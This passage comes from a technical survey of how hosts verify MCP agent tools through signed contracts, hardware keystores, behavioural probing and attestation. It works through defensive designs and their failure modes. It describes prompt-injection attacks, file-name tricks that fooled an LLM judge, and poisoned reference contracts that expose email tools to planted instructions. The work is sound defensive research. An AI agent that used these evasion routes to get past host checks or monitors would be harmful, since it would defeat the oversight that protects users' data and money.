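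The third weakness is that the documents have no expiry date, and ATSA has no way to revoke them. Suppose Acme's server loses its RESTRICTED-PLUS clearance after a bad audit, and S signs a new document for INTERNAL. The old document still passes all eight checks, because none of them compares version numbers. The operator can remove the server from the host's list or remove S's key, but removing the key also invalidates everything else S has signed. S can't fix the problem by adding an expiry field, because Metere's rules require hosts to ignore unknown fields and leave them out of the signed text. (His formal schema contradicts this by rejecting any document with an unknown field.) He lists expiry and revocation as future work.

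### Proposal 2809

Metere argues that ATSA will be of limited use until it becomes part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because other companies have no reason to publish a document that only Enclawed can process. He submitted ATSA as MCP proposal 2809. The proposal had not been adopted by 28 November 2026, when the official index, which listed only accepted and final proposals, did not include it.

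The last explicit status of proposal 2809 is from June, when Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed it as a draft on the Security Interest Group's agenda. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, an interest group can discuss a proposal, but a working group normally has to sponsor it before formal review. The maintainers close proposals that go 180 days without a sponsor, though a proposal can be revived if it gets one later. It is unclear whether 2809 has a sponsor. In late November, Model Context Protocol still listed server attestation and admission in the interest group's scope, so the subject remains open.

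The proposal also needs some rewriting because MCP's opening handshake no longer exists. The proposal lets a server deliver its document either at the fixed web address or in its reply to that handshake. A server on the user's own machine has no web address, so the handshake was its only way to present a document. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the information the handshake carried is now sent in a metadata field.

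### Checking what the agent signs

ATSA doesn't examine the contents of a call. The server can have the right clearance and the tool can be on the allowlist while the agent signs the wrong contract. Sambrook and Sovio designed their hardware-keystore architecture to prevent this. A signing request has to pass through five layers:

1. The operator registers the agent and sets the most it may ever do.
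2. Each conversation gets a short-lived session that fixes the user's exact request, a signing quota and an expiry time before the agent reads anything from outside.
3. Ordinary code checks the quota, the permitted tools and the hash of the document, and flags material from external sources.
4. A second language model judges whether the request matches what the user asked for, and uncertain cases go to a person.
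5. The hardware signs without releasing the key.

The hash check in the third layer is the strongest. If an operator has reviewed a software patch and wants the agent to commit exactly that patch, the operator registers its SHA-256 hash before the agent starts, using a command that isn't on the agent's tool list. If the agent later asks the keystore to sign anything else, the hashes differ and the code rejects the request in under a millisecond. If the operator instead asks the agent to write the fix itself, the operator has no hash to register in advance, so a person has to approve the signature.

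Sambrook and Sovio tested four models on signing tasks built on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions. Three of the models followed the planted instructions when unprotected. In 144 trials with those three, the attack success rate was 18.1% without protection and zero with all five layers of protection.

The second language model, which acts as a judge, contributed little to that result. It receives the file's name, size and part of its hash, but not its contents, and the agent chooses the name. When the expected file was `contract.txt` and the substitute was called `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the judge approved the substitute in all 60 trials, across two models. Sambrook and Sovio therefore base their guarantee on the hash where one exists, and otherwise on asking a person. That person still has to notice the substitution, and a plausible file name may fool a busy operator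 just as easily. The prototype's log also has no hash chain, so an intruder could edit it unnoticed.

### Calls to tools that don't exist

Models sometimes request tools that nobody has registered, or add parameters that a tool doesn't have. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) proposes that the host look up the requested name in its registry and reject the call if the name is missing. The host also rejects undeclared parameters, missing required ones and values of the wrong type. When several MCP servers are connected, it looks up the server and the tool as a pair, so that it can't confuse two servers' `search` tools.

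This check has to come before a gate such as RACG, because an invented tool has no contract for the gate to read. If the host runs everything the gate doesn't explicitly reject, the call to the invented tool goes through. Many programs would return an error instead. The danger is greater where software automatically matches a misspelled name to a real tool.

Iyer sent ten models prompts designed to provoke such mistakes and recorded 322 invalid calls. The models called invented tools 34 times when they wrote their calls as free JSON text, but only 3 times when the model provider's interface enforced a schema. Another test with several MCP servers produced 154 errors. The check rejected all these calls in both tests, though Iyer acknowledges that this follows from the check's definition. It can't detect a call to the wrong tool if the call fits that tool's schema.

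The check also assumes that the registry has not been tampered with. If an attacker registers a tool called `wipe_disk`, a call to it passes the check. Contract verification has to cover that case. Iyer's pipeline puts the contract verifier after the gate, although the paper elsewhere places it between the registry and the gate. Verifying contracts before the gate is the safe order, because a gate that runs first would base its decision on forged contracts.

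### The minimum a host must enforce

Even when each check works, an attacker may be able to change an action between checks. In an example from Zheng and Yang, a policy check approves a payment to `merchant:9`. An adapter then converts this name to an account number, but substitutes the attacker's account and signs the result. The signature is valid and the tool is on the allowlist, but the money goes to the attacker. The host therefore has to check the final values against what it approved earlier, just before the action.

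Enforcement on the host also has to cover every route to the same effect. An agent that can't use an unapproved email tool may still be able to send the same data with a shell command or through a browser. In Zheng and Yang's simulation, a system with all of their checks allowed no harmful action in 2,560 attacks, while the best system with some checks missing allowed a harmful action in 65.6% of them. Because they designed the attacks to probe individual checks, the results show that each check stops some attacks that the others miss, but not how often real attacks would succeed. The full sequence of checks took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave any out.

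| What the host must do | What an attacker can do if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Load the trust root from a place the agent can't write to, and lock it | Add a key and sign anything |
| Check that each signer may vouch for this server, tool and level | Use a minor signer's key to approve a sensitive tool |
| Tie each signed document to the server's address or start command | Present a genuine document from a malicious server |
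| Reject expired, revoked and superseded documents | Bring back a tool or clearance that the signer has withdrawn |
| Verify definitions and remove unapproved ones before the model sees them | Steer the model with a tool that never runs |
| Match every call to one approved tool on one server, and check its parameters | Exploit hidden tools, copied names and undeclared parameters |
| Check the final values of risky calls against what the user or operator authorized | Redirect a payment or substitute a document |
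| Send every route to the same effect through the gate | Use a shell or browser to do what the gate refused |
| Refuse the action when a check fails or can't run | Continue past a warning, or block the check to avoid it |
| Keep a log that the agent can't alter | Hide which servers and tools the agent used |

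## Tools that behave differently from their signed description

The checks in the previous section compare documents and calls but don't examine the program that answers a call. That program's behaviour can change while every signature still verifies.

If Acme runs `query_orders` on its own server, it can replace the program without changing the definition. Metere's connection to Gmail carries this risk, because Google runs the server and the host's operator sees only what it returns. If the tool runs on the user's machine, an update to a library it depends on can change its behavior without a new release from Acme. The contract may also have been wrong when Acme signed it.

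### Descriptions that never matched the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. The tools came from 2,214 real MCP servers, and 9.93% of them, about 1,900, had a mismatch. Shi and colleagues count a tool as consistent only if its code performs the functions the description claims and has no effects on its surroundings that the description omits. They illustrate the types of mismatch with a file-search tool:

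| Mismatch | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage too |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Different function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Vague description | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
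| Undeclared change | "Search local files by name" | Lets every user modify the folder |
| Undeclared data flow | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the search term |

Overclaiming was especially common, and it is more likely to cause a failed task than a theft, so 9.93% is not the share of dangerous tools. Many mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as outdated documentation. But a gate can't account for an effect that the contract omits, whatever the reason.

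Shi and colleagues found the mismatches with DCIChecker, a program that collects a tool's code, including its helper functions, and gives it to a language model. One prompt asks whether the description fits the code, and another asks the model to look for inconsistencies. If the answers conflict, a third prompt is used to decide between them. Because a language model makes these judgments, the 9.93% includes some errors. A reviewer with access to the source code could run a check like this before signing a contract, when it would be most useful.

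### One pinned version, fifteen sets of dependencies

In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reported a finding from the lab of Corelight, a network security company. An MCP server configured to run one fixed release had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Twenty-three of its 69 packages had changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit. The servers on the same workstation had access to the firewall and other management systems, so any code that entered through a dependency had that access too.

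The workstation started its servers with uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. One community server's project supplied a lock file listing the exact version and hash of every dependency, but uvx ignored it and used the package's declared requirements. It therefore chose versions of roughly 60 packages again whenever it rebuilt the environment. The start command stayed the same, so a host that compared it with a signed copy, a check that would have stopped MCPoison, would not have detected any change in the package versions.

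Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. The sample was not random, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but the problem clearly extends beyond one badly configured machine. In August 2025, an automatic update through uvx broke an MCP server for the Lean programming language, according to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). The server's developer pinned the MCP library to one exact version, which prevents the same failure but leaves the library's own dependencies free to change.

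Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each one to an exact commit (a recorded state of the source code), installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched it directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and their installed packages still matched the lists from installation day.

Freezing also keeps old vulnerabilities in place. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some were relevant to security. James Lagermann, who found the original drift, runs nightly vulnerability checks on the servers he maintains. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends an internal copy of the package registry that holds back new versions for 24 to 72 hours, by which time most malicious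 releases have been withdrawn.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding a hash of the dependency tree to each tool's signed record, which the host compares with known-good values before every call. This check would fail constantly if the tool's dependencies weren't locked. One server in Corelight's lab had accumulated 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days. The publisher would have to lock the dependencies and then sign a new record for each update.

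### Comparing a tool's answers with recorded ones

A list of installed packages is no help when the program runs on someone else's server. ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, ignores the code and compares a tool's answers with answers recorded when the tool was trusted:

1. At admission, ProbeID generates valid inputs, called probes, from the tool's schema. It sends them to the trusted tool and stores the responses.
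2. When the host later has to choose between tools with the same description, ProbeID secretly draws *m* of the stored probes and sends them to every candidate.
3. It puts each response into a canonical form, which also removes fields that normally change, such as timestamps and request numbers.
4. It measures how far each response is from the stored one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the distances for each candidate.
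5. It selects the candidate with the smallest average, or abstains.

Suppose a unit converter returns four fields and a replacement gets one of them wrong on one probe. The distance for that probe is 0.25. If the replacement makes this mistake on half the probes, its average distance is 0.125, while a genuine tool that always gives the same answers scores 0.

ProbeID abstains if the smallest average exceeds a set limit, because then no candidate resembles the trusted tool. It also abstains if the two best candidates are too close to tell apart. A host that is only rechecking a tool it already uses has one candidate, so only the first test applies.

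Chen and colleagues prove how many probes are enough to select the right tool:

*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/*δ*)

The candidates are *n* registered tools and up to *k* squatters, and *δ* is the acceptable probability of a wrong choice. The margin *γ* is the least amount by which a wrong candidate's expected distance exceeds the genuine tool's. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a candidate's measured average distance is off by *γ*/2 or more to 2*e*^(−*mγ*²/2). If every average is off by less than *γ*/2, the genuine tool has the smallest one. Adding this bound over all *n* + *k* candidates and requiring the total to stay below *δ* gives the formula.

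With *γ* = 0.5, nine candidates and *δ* = 0.05, the first factor is 2/0.25 = 8 and the logarithm is ln 360 ≈ 5.89. Their product is about 47.1, so 48 probes are enough. ProbeID sends each probe to all nine candidates, which makes 432 calls. Ninety candidates would need 66 probes each, but reducing the margin *γ* to 0.1 would raise the number for nine candidates to 1,178 each. Detecting a replacement that is nearly right therefore takes far more probes per candidate than detecting crude ones among many candidates.

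The 48 probes are enough for a forced choice. To guarantee an answer rather than an abstention, the proof requires four times as many, or 189 in this example. Both results assume that the genuine tool is among the candidates, that ProbeID draws the probes at random, and that one response doesn't affect the next.

The probes have to be secret because a replacement that recognized them could pass every time by answering them correctly, and still misbehave on all other inputs. If a replacement gives the right answer on a fraction *ρ* of inputs, it passes *m* secret probes with probability *ρ*^*m*. For *ρ* = 0.9 and 16 probes, that is about 19%.

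### What ProbeID detected

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on cached responses from real tools, with artificial squatters that copied the descriptions but changed the answers. With two to eight squatters, ProbeID selected the genuine tool 95.6% of the time. Methods that read only the descriptions did about as well as guessing. All of ProbeID's misses were ties, in which a squatter's canonical responses matched the genuine tool's on every available probe.

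This figure comes from a test that included a tool only if at least one squatter was distinguishable from it, and a simple check for exact equality scored just as well. ProbeID also had to choose every time, with at most 12 probes. When Chen and colleagues applied the stricter thresholds from their theory to the cases with eight squatters, ProbeID decided only 69 of 450, all correctly.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues measured the effect on an agent. They took 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use live servers, and replaced the genuine servers with altered ones under the same names. They then repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find wrong values, and called a task tainted if the agent had received at least one wrong value.

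| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls with wrong values | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

ProbeID refused no calls when the servers were genuine. The numbers of tainted tasks were the same in all three repetitions. The benchmark scored every task as successful with and without the altered servers, so an operator who monitored only task completion would have missed the wrong values.

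In this test, ProbeID used up to 512 probes per check and made 126,428 probe calls. In a later run, exact equality with at most 32 probes per check left 8 tasks tainted and needed only 8,412 calls. The difference arises because ProbeID's distance rule gives partial scores. Exact equality treats a converter that gets one of several fields wrong as a full mismatch, but the distance rule gives it only a small distance. Partial scoring is more useful for tools whose answers vary slightly from call to call.

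Chen and colleagues also monitored 59 tools on 16 published servers for eleven weeks. The recorded server versions never changed, but the responses of 7 tools did. Three were weather tools with new data. Three others changed after a reinstallation, apparently because, as with Corelight's server, their software kit accepted a range of versions of a validation library. The seventh, which recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, moved steadily away from its recorded answers until the distance reached its maximum of 1.00 after 55 days. Chen and colleagues traced that change to the online service behind the tool but could not identify the cause. They found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

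ProbeID can't distinguish such changes from attacks, and each legitimate change it refuses requires a new reference. It would be a poor fit for `query_orders`, whose correct answers change whenever a customer buys something. It may also miss real changes if it has few probes. When Chen and colleagues applied the exact-equality rule to the last set of responses, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe each.

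### Changes that no probe reached

All 20 wrong values that got past ProbeID in the agent test came from two tools. One, `determinant`, calculates a property of a matrix the agent stored earlier under a name. The probe generator invented names for matrices that nobody had stored, so the genuine server and the altered one both replied that the matrix didn't exist. The other, `convert_batch`, takes a list of conversion requests. The generator could produce only seven different probes for it, and none used a conversion that the altered server got wrong. Both tools had a measured distance of exactly 0, so repeating the probes would not have helped. Someone would have to write better ones, such as a sequence that stores a matrix before asking for its determinant.

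ProbeID also can't observe side effects that leave the response unchanged. If a file-search tool returned the right files but secretly uploaded the search term, it would still match its reference. If the reference came from a compromised tool, ProbeID would accept the compromised behaviour as genuine.

Probing a tool also means running it. This is harmless for a calculator, but probing `send_email` hundreds of times could send hundreds of real emails. Chen and colleagues recommend using a resettable sandbox or a dry-run mode for such tools, and abstaining where neither exists. Hosts most need to verify tools whose actions can't be undone, but when those tools run on a remote server, a sandbox is available only if the operator provides one.

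The probes are also hard to keep secret. The agent test used all of a tool's probes at every check, so a malicious server could have recorded them and learned which inputs to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues exclude this attacker from their guarantee. A host could use a small sample of the probes each time and replace the full set regularly, but the host would need a copy of the tool that it still trusts to produce reference answers for the new probes.

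### Hardware evidence of which code runs

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that hardware attestation can give a host evidence of which program is running on a remote server it can't inspect. The host sends the server a new random number so that an old report can't be reused. The server's processor returns a signed report containing this number and a measurement, a hash of the code and configuration loaded into a protected area. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a verifier then evaluates the report and may compare it with reference values from an outside source.

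Attestation would let the host check the code digest in the `query_orders` contract, which it otherwise has to take on trust when the tool is remote. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports that current technologies from Intel, AMD and Arm can cover an entire virtual machine, so a measurement could include the tool's dependencies. If those dependencies changed every two days, as they did on Corelight's workstation, the reference value would have to change just as often.

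Researchers have begun to apply this to MCP. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that evaluates a policy inside the protected area before each tool call and uses attestation to check the servers. In Omega's evaluation, tool servers without hardware-backed attestation were trivial to impersonate. Another design, AttestMCP, adds attestation of a server's capabilities to the protocol itself. Both require the server's operator to cooperate, so a host can't impose attestation on a service such as Gmail.

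A matching measurement shows that the program is the one on record, but not that it is benign. If Acme's reviewers overlooked a hidden routine, the program would still pass attestation with that routine in it. If the source code is secret, outsiders can't connect the measurement to code they have reviewed, so they learn only that the program hasn't changed since the last check.

The report also describes the program as it started, but data from outside services can change a tool's answers later, as probably happened with the documentation tool in Chen and colleagues' study. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as strong as the protected hardware, the freshness of the reference values and the trust placed in the hardware maker.

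### What each method can observe

An operator can also record what a server loads as it runs. BlueRock, a security company, offers a free sensor for MCP servers written in Python. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source MCP server monitoring for Python apps* (2026), the sensor logs the hash of every module the server loads, including indirect dependencies. It would probably have exposed the changes on Corelight's workstation, but the free version records events without blocking them.

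| Method | What it observes | Can it check a remote operator's server? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed definition | The tool's text and schema | Yes | Any change to the code alone |
| Lock file with hashes | The exact packages installed | Only if the operator provides evidence | Malicious code in an approved package |
| Runtime sensor | The modules the server loads | Only if the operator installs it | What the modules do |
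| DCIChecker | The description and the source code | Only with the source, and no proof that it is what runs | Changes after the check, and the model's own errors |
| ProbeID | Answers to selected inputs | Yes | Side effects, and inputs it never tries |
| Hardware attestation | The code loaded at startup | Yes, if the operator supports it | Whether the code is benign, and changes in outside services |

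ContractGuard's run-time check also examines real outputs, but only for facts that the contract doesn't declare, so a wrong conversion would pass.

ProbeID and attestation complement each other. ProbeID detected that the documentation tool's answers had changed, which attestation of the local server would probably have missed. If a new version of a program secretly uploaded files but still gave the same answers, attestation would expose the new version.

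A hidden routine present at the first review could evade every method in the table except source code inspection, which might also miss it. Aun and colleagues built a signed text-extraction tool with such a routine. The tool kept a salary sheet from one call and added it to the next invoice it sent to a permitted text-recognition service. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts where a tool may send data, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial with its kernel-level controls on. It never stopped the hidden transfer, because the destination was allowed.

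Aun and colleagues' alternative runs each call in new, disposable copies of the tool and gives the copy that contacts a service only the data that service may see, so it doesn't need to detect the routine. In 153 attack runs they detected no unauthorized disclosure, while the other defences they tested, including a weakened version of their own, let data through in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The method needs control over the machine the tool runs on, so it can't protect data that a host sends to a tool run by a remote operator. It also limits only what a tool can disclose, so a malicious tool could still send a harmful command to a service it is allowed to use.

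## What happens when the attestation is poisoned

A poisoned attestation is a signed statement that passes verification although an attacker chose its contents. Hosts check every presented contract against the reference, so a poisoned reference can do more damage than one malicious tool. Iyer and Babu assume this does not happen. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which proposes another signing framework for agent tools, likewise assumes that no attacker controls the certificate authorities, people or organizations behind it. No configuration in the ContractGuard tests altered a reference, so there are no measurements of a forged one's effects, but the published rules are precise enough to work out most of them.

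### Six points of compromise

Suppose a company's reviewers sign a reference contract for `send_email`, a store keeps it, and an update service delivers it to the company's hosts. An attacker could interfere at six points.

| Point of compromise | What the attacker can change | Checks that still pass | Who it reaches | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer's key | Any contract the key may sign | All | Every host that accepts the key | A signature the signer has no record of making |
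| Review or build before signing | The contents of a release or reference | All | Every host that accepts the result | Review records and the document itself |
| Stored references | Which genuine document a host gets, or anything at all if hosts don't verify signatures | The signature check, and sometimes the version and date checks | Every host that uses the store | Missing or outdated entries, and differences from backups |
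| Delivery of updates | Which version a host gets, and when | The signature check, and the version check on a host that never saw a newer version | Hosts on that route, possibly only one | Different versions on different hosts |
| Host's trust root | Which keys the host accepts | All, on that host | One host, or the whole company if it distributes the list centrally | An unfamiliar key on the list |
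| Verifier | The result of any check | Whichever the attacker chooses | Hosts that run the altered code | Documents that fail in an unaltered verifier |

The first two compromises are the most serious because they can reach every host and leave no invalid signature. An altered verifier affects fewer hosts and is easier to prove afterwards, since any unaltered copy of the verifier will reject the forged document.

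Key theft and key misuse require different repairs. A thief who copies a private key can work offline and keep signing until hosts stop accepting the key. If the key sits in hardware like Sambrook and Sovio's, an attacker can only misuse it through a valid session and must stop signing when the operator closes that session. The operator can then keep the key, but has to find every document signed with it in the meantime.

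A stolen key also lets the thief rewrite records. In Liu and Yu's study of delegation between companies, all three designs accepted a chain after a thief had rewritten the latest records, provided one company had signed all those records. The thief could not change a record once another company had signed a later record containing its hash. Copies and signatures from other parties are therefore better evidence than the signer's own archive.

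If the attacker acts before the tool is signed, a transparency log shows the expected signer publishing the expected tool. Aun and colleagues assume that a malicious release also performs its advertised function, so it passes ordinary tests. A clean release history is also weak evidence that a tool is safe. According to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the email package postmark-mcp behaved correctly for fifteen releases before one added line copied every outgoing message to an attacker.

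An attacker who controls only the store can't write new signed references, but can delete existing ones. If ContractGuard drops tools that have no reference, deleting a tool's reference disables that tool. If ContractGuard instead accepts such tools on a trusted signature alone, deleting the reference for `send_email` turns off the field comparison for that tool.

An attacker who controls delivery has similar power over when records and updates arrive. The central ledger in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* protects the contents of its records with signatures and hashes, but relies on an honest operator to keep them available and in order. If an update service withholds a correction from one host, that host can keep using a poisoned reference after everyone else has replaced it.

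Testing can find mistakes in a verifier. Liu and Yu gave theirs 27,000 deliberately altered records, and it accepted none of them. But such a test covers only the version of the code that was tested, so it would not detect an attacker replacing the code later.

Investigators also need to know which contract each host used at the time of the attack. *MCP-38* points out that MCP has no permanent record of changes to tools. Unless the host logs the contract it passes to the gate, an attacker can poison a reference, exploit it and restore the original, leaving little evidence.

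### The restore step turned against the defender

In the earlier `send_email` example, the attacker forged the contract that the server presented, and ContractGuard replaced it with the correct reference. Now suppose the server is honest and the reference contains the forged values: `send_email` can run from the starting state, it produces `summary_ready` as well as `email_sent`, and its risk is low. The user again asks only for a summary.

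1. The server presents its honest contract with a valid signature from a trusted signer, so the level 1 check passes.
2. Level 2 compares the contract with the reference. The preconditions, effects and risk label differ, so ContractGuard overwrites all three honest values with the forged ones.
3. The gate searches for the cheapest path. The forged contract offers a path of length 1, against 2 for reading and summarizing the message.
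4. The forged label says low risk, so the gate skips the authorization check and shows the model only `send_email`.
5. If a search result or other text in the model's context contains an instruction to send the thread to a stranger, the model now has the tool to do it.
6. After the call, level 3 compares the tool's output with the effects in the forged reference. The output, `email_sent`, is on that list, so the check removes nothing.

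The result depends on how the host records the tool's effects. RACG's original rule adds every declared effect to the state, so it would add `summary_ready` and mark the task as complete without a summary. ContractGuard's level 3 adds only declared effects that also appear in the real output, so `summary_ready` stays missing. The gate then repeats its search, finds the same shortcut and shows `send_email` again.

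The missing summary is a clue, but ContractGuard isn't designed to detect it, because the runtime check ignores declared effects that never appear. Checking for those too would have exposed this forgery, but only after the first email had been sent.

The forged reference also weakens the runtime check for other tools. For example, it could list `external_approved` as an effect of a search tool. If an attacker then makes the search return that fact, level 3 accepts it as a declared effect, and the gate can show the tool for sharing files with outsiders.

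### Is it worse than no defence?

Iyer and Babu write that ContractGuard "degrades to no defense" if an attacker can forge a trusted signature or replace the reference. Whether this is right depends on what "no defense" means.

A gate with a poisoned reference may still offer more protection than no gate. In Iyer and Babu's RACG tests, an agent with every tool visible had 26 medium- or high-risk tools available at each step. An attacker who poisons one reference exposes one tool, which they must choose in advance, while the references for the other tools keep working. But an attacker with the signing key could poison them all.

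The statement is too mild when the comparison is with RACG on its own. The table below shows whether `send_email` is visible during the summary task. It includes two other ways of handling a mismatch between the contracts, which are refusing the tool and raising an alert (the host warns someone but continues with the server's contract).

| Server's contract | Reference | No comparison | Restore | Refuse | Alert |
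|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Forged | Honest | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Visible, with a warning |
| Honest | Forged | Hidden | **Visible** | Hidden | Hidden, with a warning |
| Forged | Forged the same way | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible, with no warning |

In the third row, the user would have been safe without ContractGuard. Restoring makes the gate depend on the reference instead of the server's contract, so the gate still depends on one document. If *p* is the probability that the server's contract is forged and *q* is the probability that the reference is forged, the chance of exposure is *p* without ContractGuard and *q* with it. ContractGuard therefore helps only if *q* is smaller than *p*.

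Iyer and Babu compare their assumption to the one behind secure websites, where browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch for each site's identity. But a poisoned reference changes how the host treats the honest server, an important difference that the comparison leaves out. A compromised certificate authority can help an impostor pass as a bank, but it doesn't alter the pages that the real bank sends.

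A poisoned reference can also reach many agents at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who compromises one tool in a shared registry and uses its responses to send malicious instructions to many otherwise unconnected agents. With a poisoned reference, the attacker may not need to compromise the tool or its publisher, because each subscribed host itself overwrites the legitimate contract.

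The false confidence is harder to measure, and Iyer and Babu did not study how operators respond to ContractGuard. An operator who believes every contract has been checked might reasonably remove a confirmation step that seems redundant. If a host logs each restored contract as a correction, investigators could also wrongly conclude that the honest server sent bad contracts and ContractGuard repaired them.

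### Restore, refuse or alert

Refusing any tool whose two contracts disagree is safer than restoring, because the attacker then has to forge both contracts in the same way. The chance of that can't exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*, and if the two forgeries are independent, it is *p* × *q*. With invented values of 1% for *p* and 0.1% for *q*, the chance of exposure is 1 in 100 without a comparison, 1 in 1,000 with restoring and 1 in 100,000 with refusing.

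The last figure depends heavily on the reference being independent of the publisher. If the publisher signs both the presented contract and the reference with the same key, an attacker who steals that key can produce a matching pair. The advantage of refusing comes from having a second party review the tool, using its own key and store.

Refusal makes tools less available, because an attacker who can change either contract can take the tool out of service. Poisoning the shared references could stop a whole company's agents. RACG also avoids a high-risk tool when a safer path exists, so an attacker who gets the safer tool refused may push the gate toward the riskier one, though the authorization check would still apply to the riskier tool.

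Legitimate changes would also cause refusals. Chen and colleagues saw answers change in 7 of 59 tools over eleven weeks. At that rate, a host with 100 tools would see changed answers in about 12 of them, or roughly one a week. In a further test on 38 read-only tools, one of their stricter rules refused every legitimate update that changed an answer. These figures measure changes in behaviour, and contracts may change less often, but someone would have to review each refusal before the tool could return to use.

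Metere's open version of Enclawed raises an alert, which lets the agent keep working and preserves the disagreement as evidence. Alerting is reasonable for a read-only tool if someone looks at the alert soon. It works poorly for payments and email, because the action may be over before anyone reads the alert.

A host could therefore refuse high-risk tools and raise alerts for low-risk ones, but it must not rely on the reference alone for the risk level, since a forged reference could label a high-risk tool as low-risk. It can use the higher of the two labels, as RACG's annotators did, because too high a label only adds an authorization step, while too low a label can expose a tool.

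The rule could also replace refusal in some cases. The host would keep the higher risk label, every precondition and authorization in either contract, and only the effects listed in both. In the summary example, the result would match the honest contract, and `send_email` would stay hidden. An update that legitimately relaxed a requirement would have no effect until reviewers changed the reference. Iyer and Babu did not test this approach, and it produces a combined contract that nobody has signed.

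### Must the attacker still forge effects?

Iyer and Babu describe one partial mitigation for a compromised reference. They argue that because the gate ignores tools that don't lead to the goal, an attacker still has to forge a tool's effects as well as its risk label.

Their own results suggest otherwise for tasks that already need the tool, since changing only the risk label, or only the authorization list, gave an injection success rate of 0.25. A poisoned reference would give the gate the same altered fields. If it labels `send_email` as low-risk and the user wants a reply sent, the gate shows the tool as soon as a draft exists, and a planted instruction can supply a different address.

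A false risk label is also easier to hide than a false effect. A reviewer who reads that `send_email` produces a summary should be suspicious, but risk labels involve judgement, and honest people can disagree about them. RACG's annotators did so over whether creating a draft is low- or medium-risk, and whether a calendar change that could move a legal deadline should count as high-risk. Iyer and Babu recommend concentrating protection on preconditions and effects. That would leave less protection for risk labels, where a malicious change looks most like an ordinary opinion.

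A third route is to poison the tool description in the reference. When a presented contract has an untrusted signer, level 1 replaces it with the reference, including the description. A poisoned description of a harmless, frequently used tool such as `read_email` could then steer the model without any forged effects. The gate would still limit the damage to tools visible at the time.

### References recorded from a compromised tool

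ProbeID, Chen and colleagues' method of comparing a tool's answers with recorded reference answers, depends on those references in the same way. If a reference was recorded from a compromised tool, ProbeID accepts the compromised behaviour and rejects the correct behaviour.

If someone records the reference answers from the earlier unit converter, which gets one of its four fields wrong on half of all inputs, the distances swap. The compromised converter then scores 0, and Acme's repaired version scores 0.125. If ProbeID has to choose between the two, it picks the compromised one.

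More probes make this mistake more certain. With ten random probes, the chance that all of them miss the wrong answers is 1 in 1,024. The calculation that normally selects the genuine tool now selects the compromised one just as reliably, because it only measures how closely a tool matches the reference.

ProbeID does less damage than ContractGuard here because it doesn't overwrite anything. If the repaired converter is the only candidate and its distance exceeds the limit, the host refuses it and the user loses the tool. That refusal gives someone a reason to investigate. But it looks the same as the refusal of a malicious replacement, so a hurried operator might reinstall the compromised version to clear the warning.

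Other kinds of reference have the same weakness. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, approved tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with trusted baselines before the agent runs. An attacker who could alter the baselines could make an agent with the attacker's prompt pass and an unmodified agent fail. With hardware attestation, if the reference measurement came from a compromised build, that build would pass and a clean one would fail.

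### Honest mistakes by reviewers

A reviewer's mistake can make a reference false, even without an attacker. Suppose a reviewer forgets to list `payment_confirmed` among the authorizations for `transfer_funds`, while Acme's own contract includes it. ContractGuard then deletes Acme's correct requirement on every host that uses the reference. During a task that involves a payment, the gate shows the tool without asking the user to confirm.

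A mistake isn't aimed at anyone, so it may sit unnoticed for months without causing harm. But an attacker who can read the references may find it and exploit it without breaking into anything. The reviewer's notes should make the cause easier to establish than in an attack, and embarrassment is perhaps the only motive anyone would have to hide it.

Repeating the check won't find the error. Iyer describes the same limit in the study of calls to invented tools, where the program that rejected bad calls and the program that counted them read the same registry, so neither could detect a wrong entry in it. In the payment example, an audit that compares every host with the company's references would report perfect agreement. Only a different source could reveal the mistake, such as Acme's contract, the tool's code or its observed behaviour. The host's silent restore discards the contract.

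We don't know how often reviewers make such mistakes, and the RACG study gives no figure for how often its two annotators disagreed. Honest mistakes may well be more common than attacks, which is another reason for a person to investigate a mismatch before concluding that the server is wrong.

### Is one source easier to protect than thousands?

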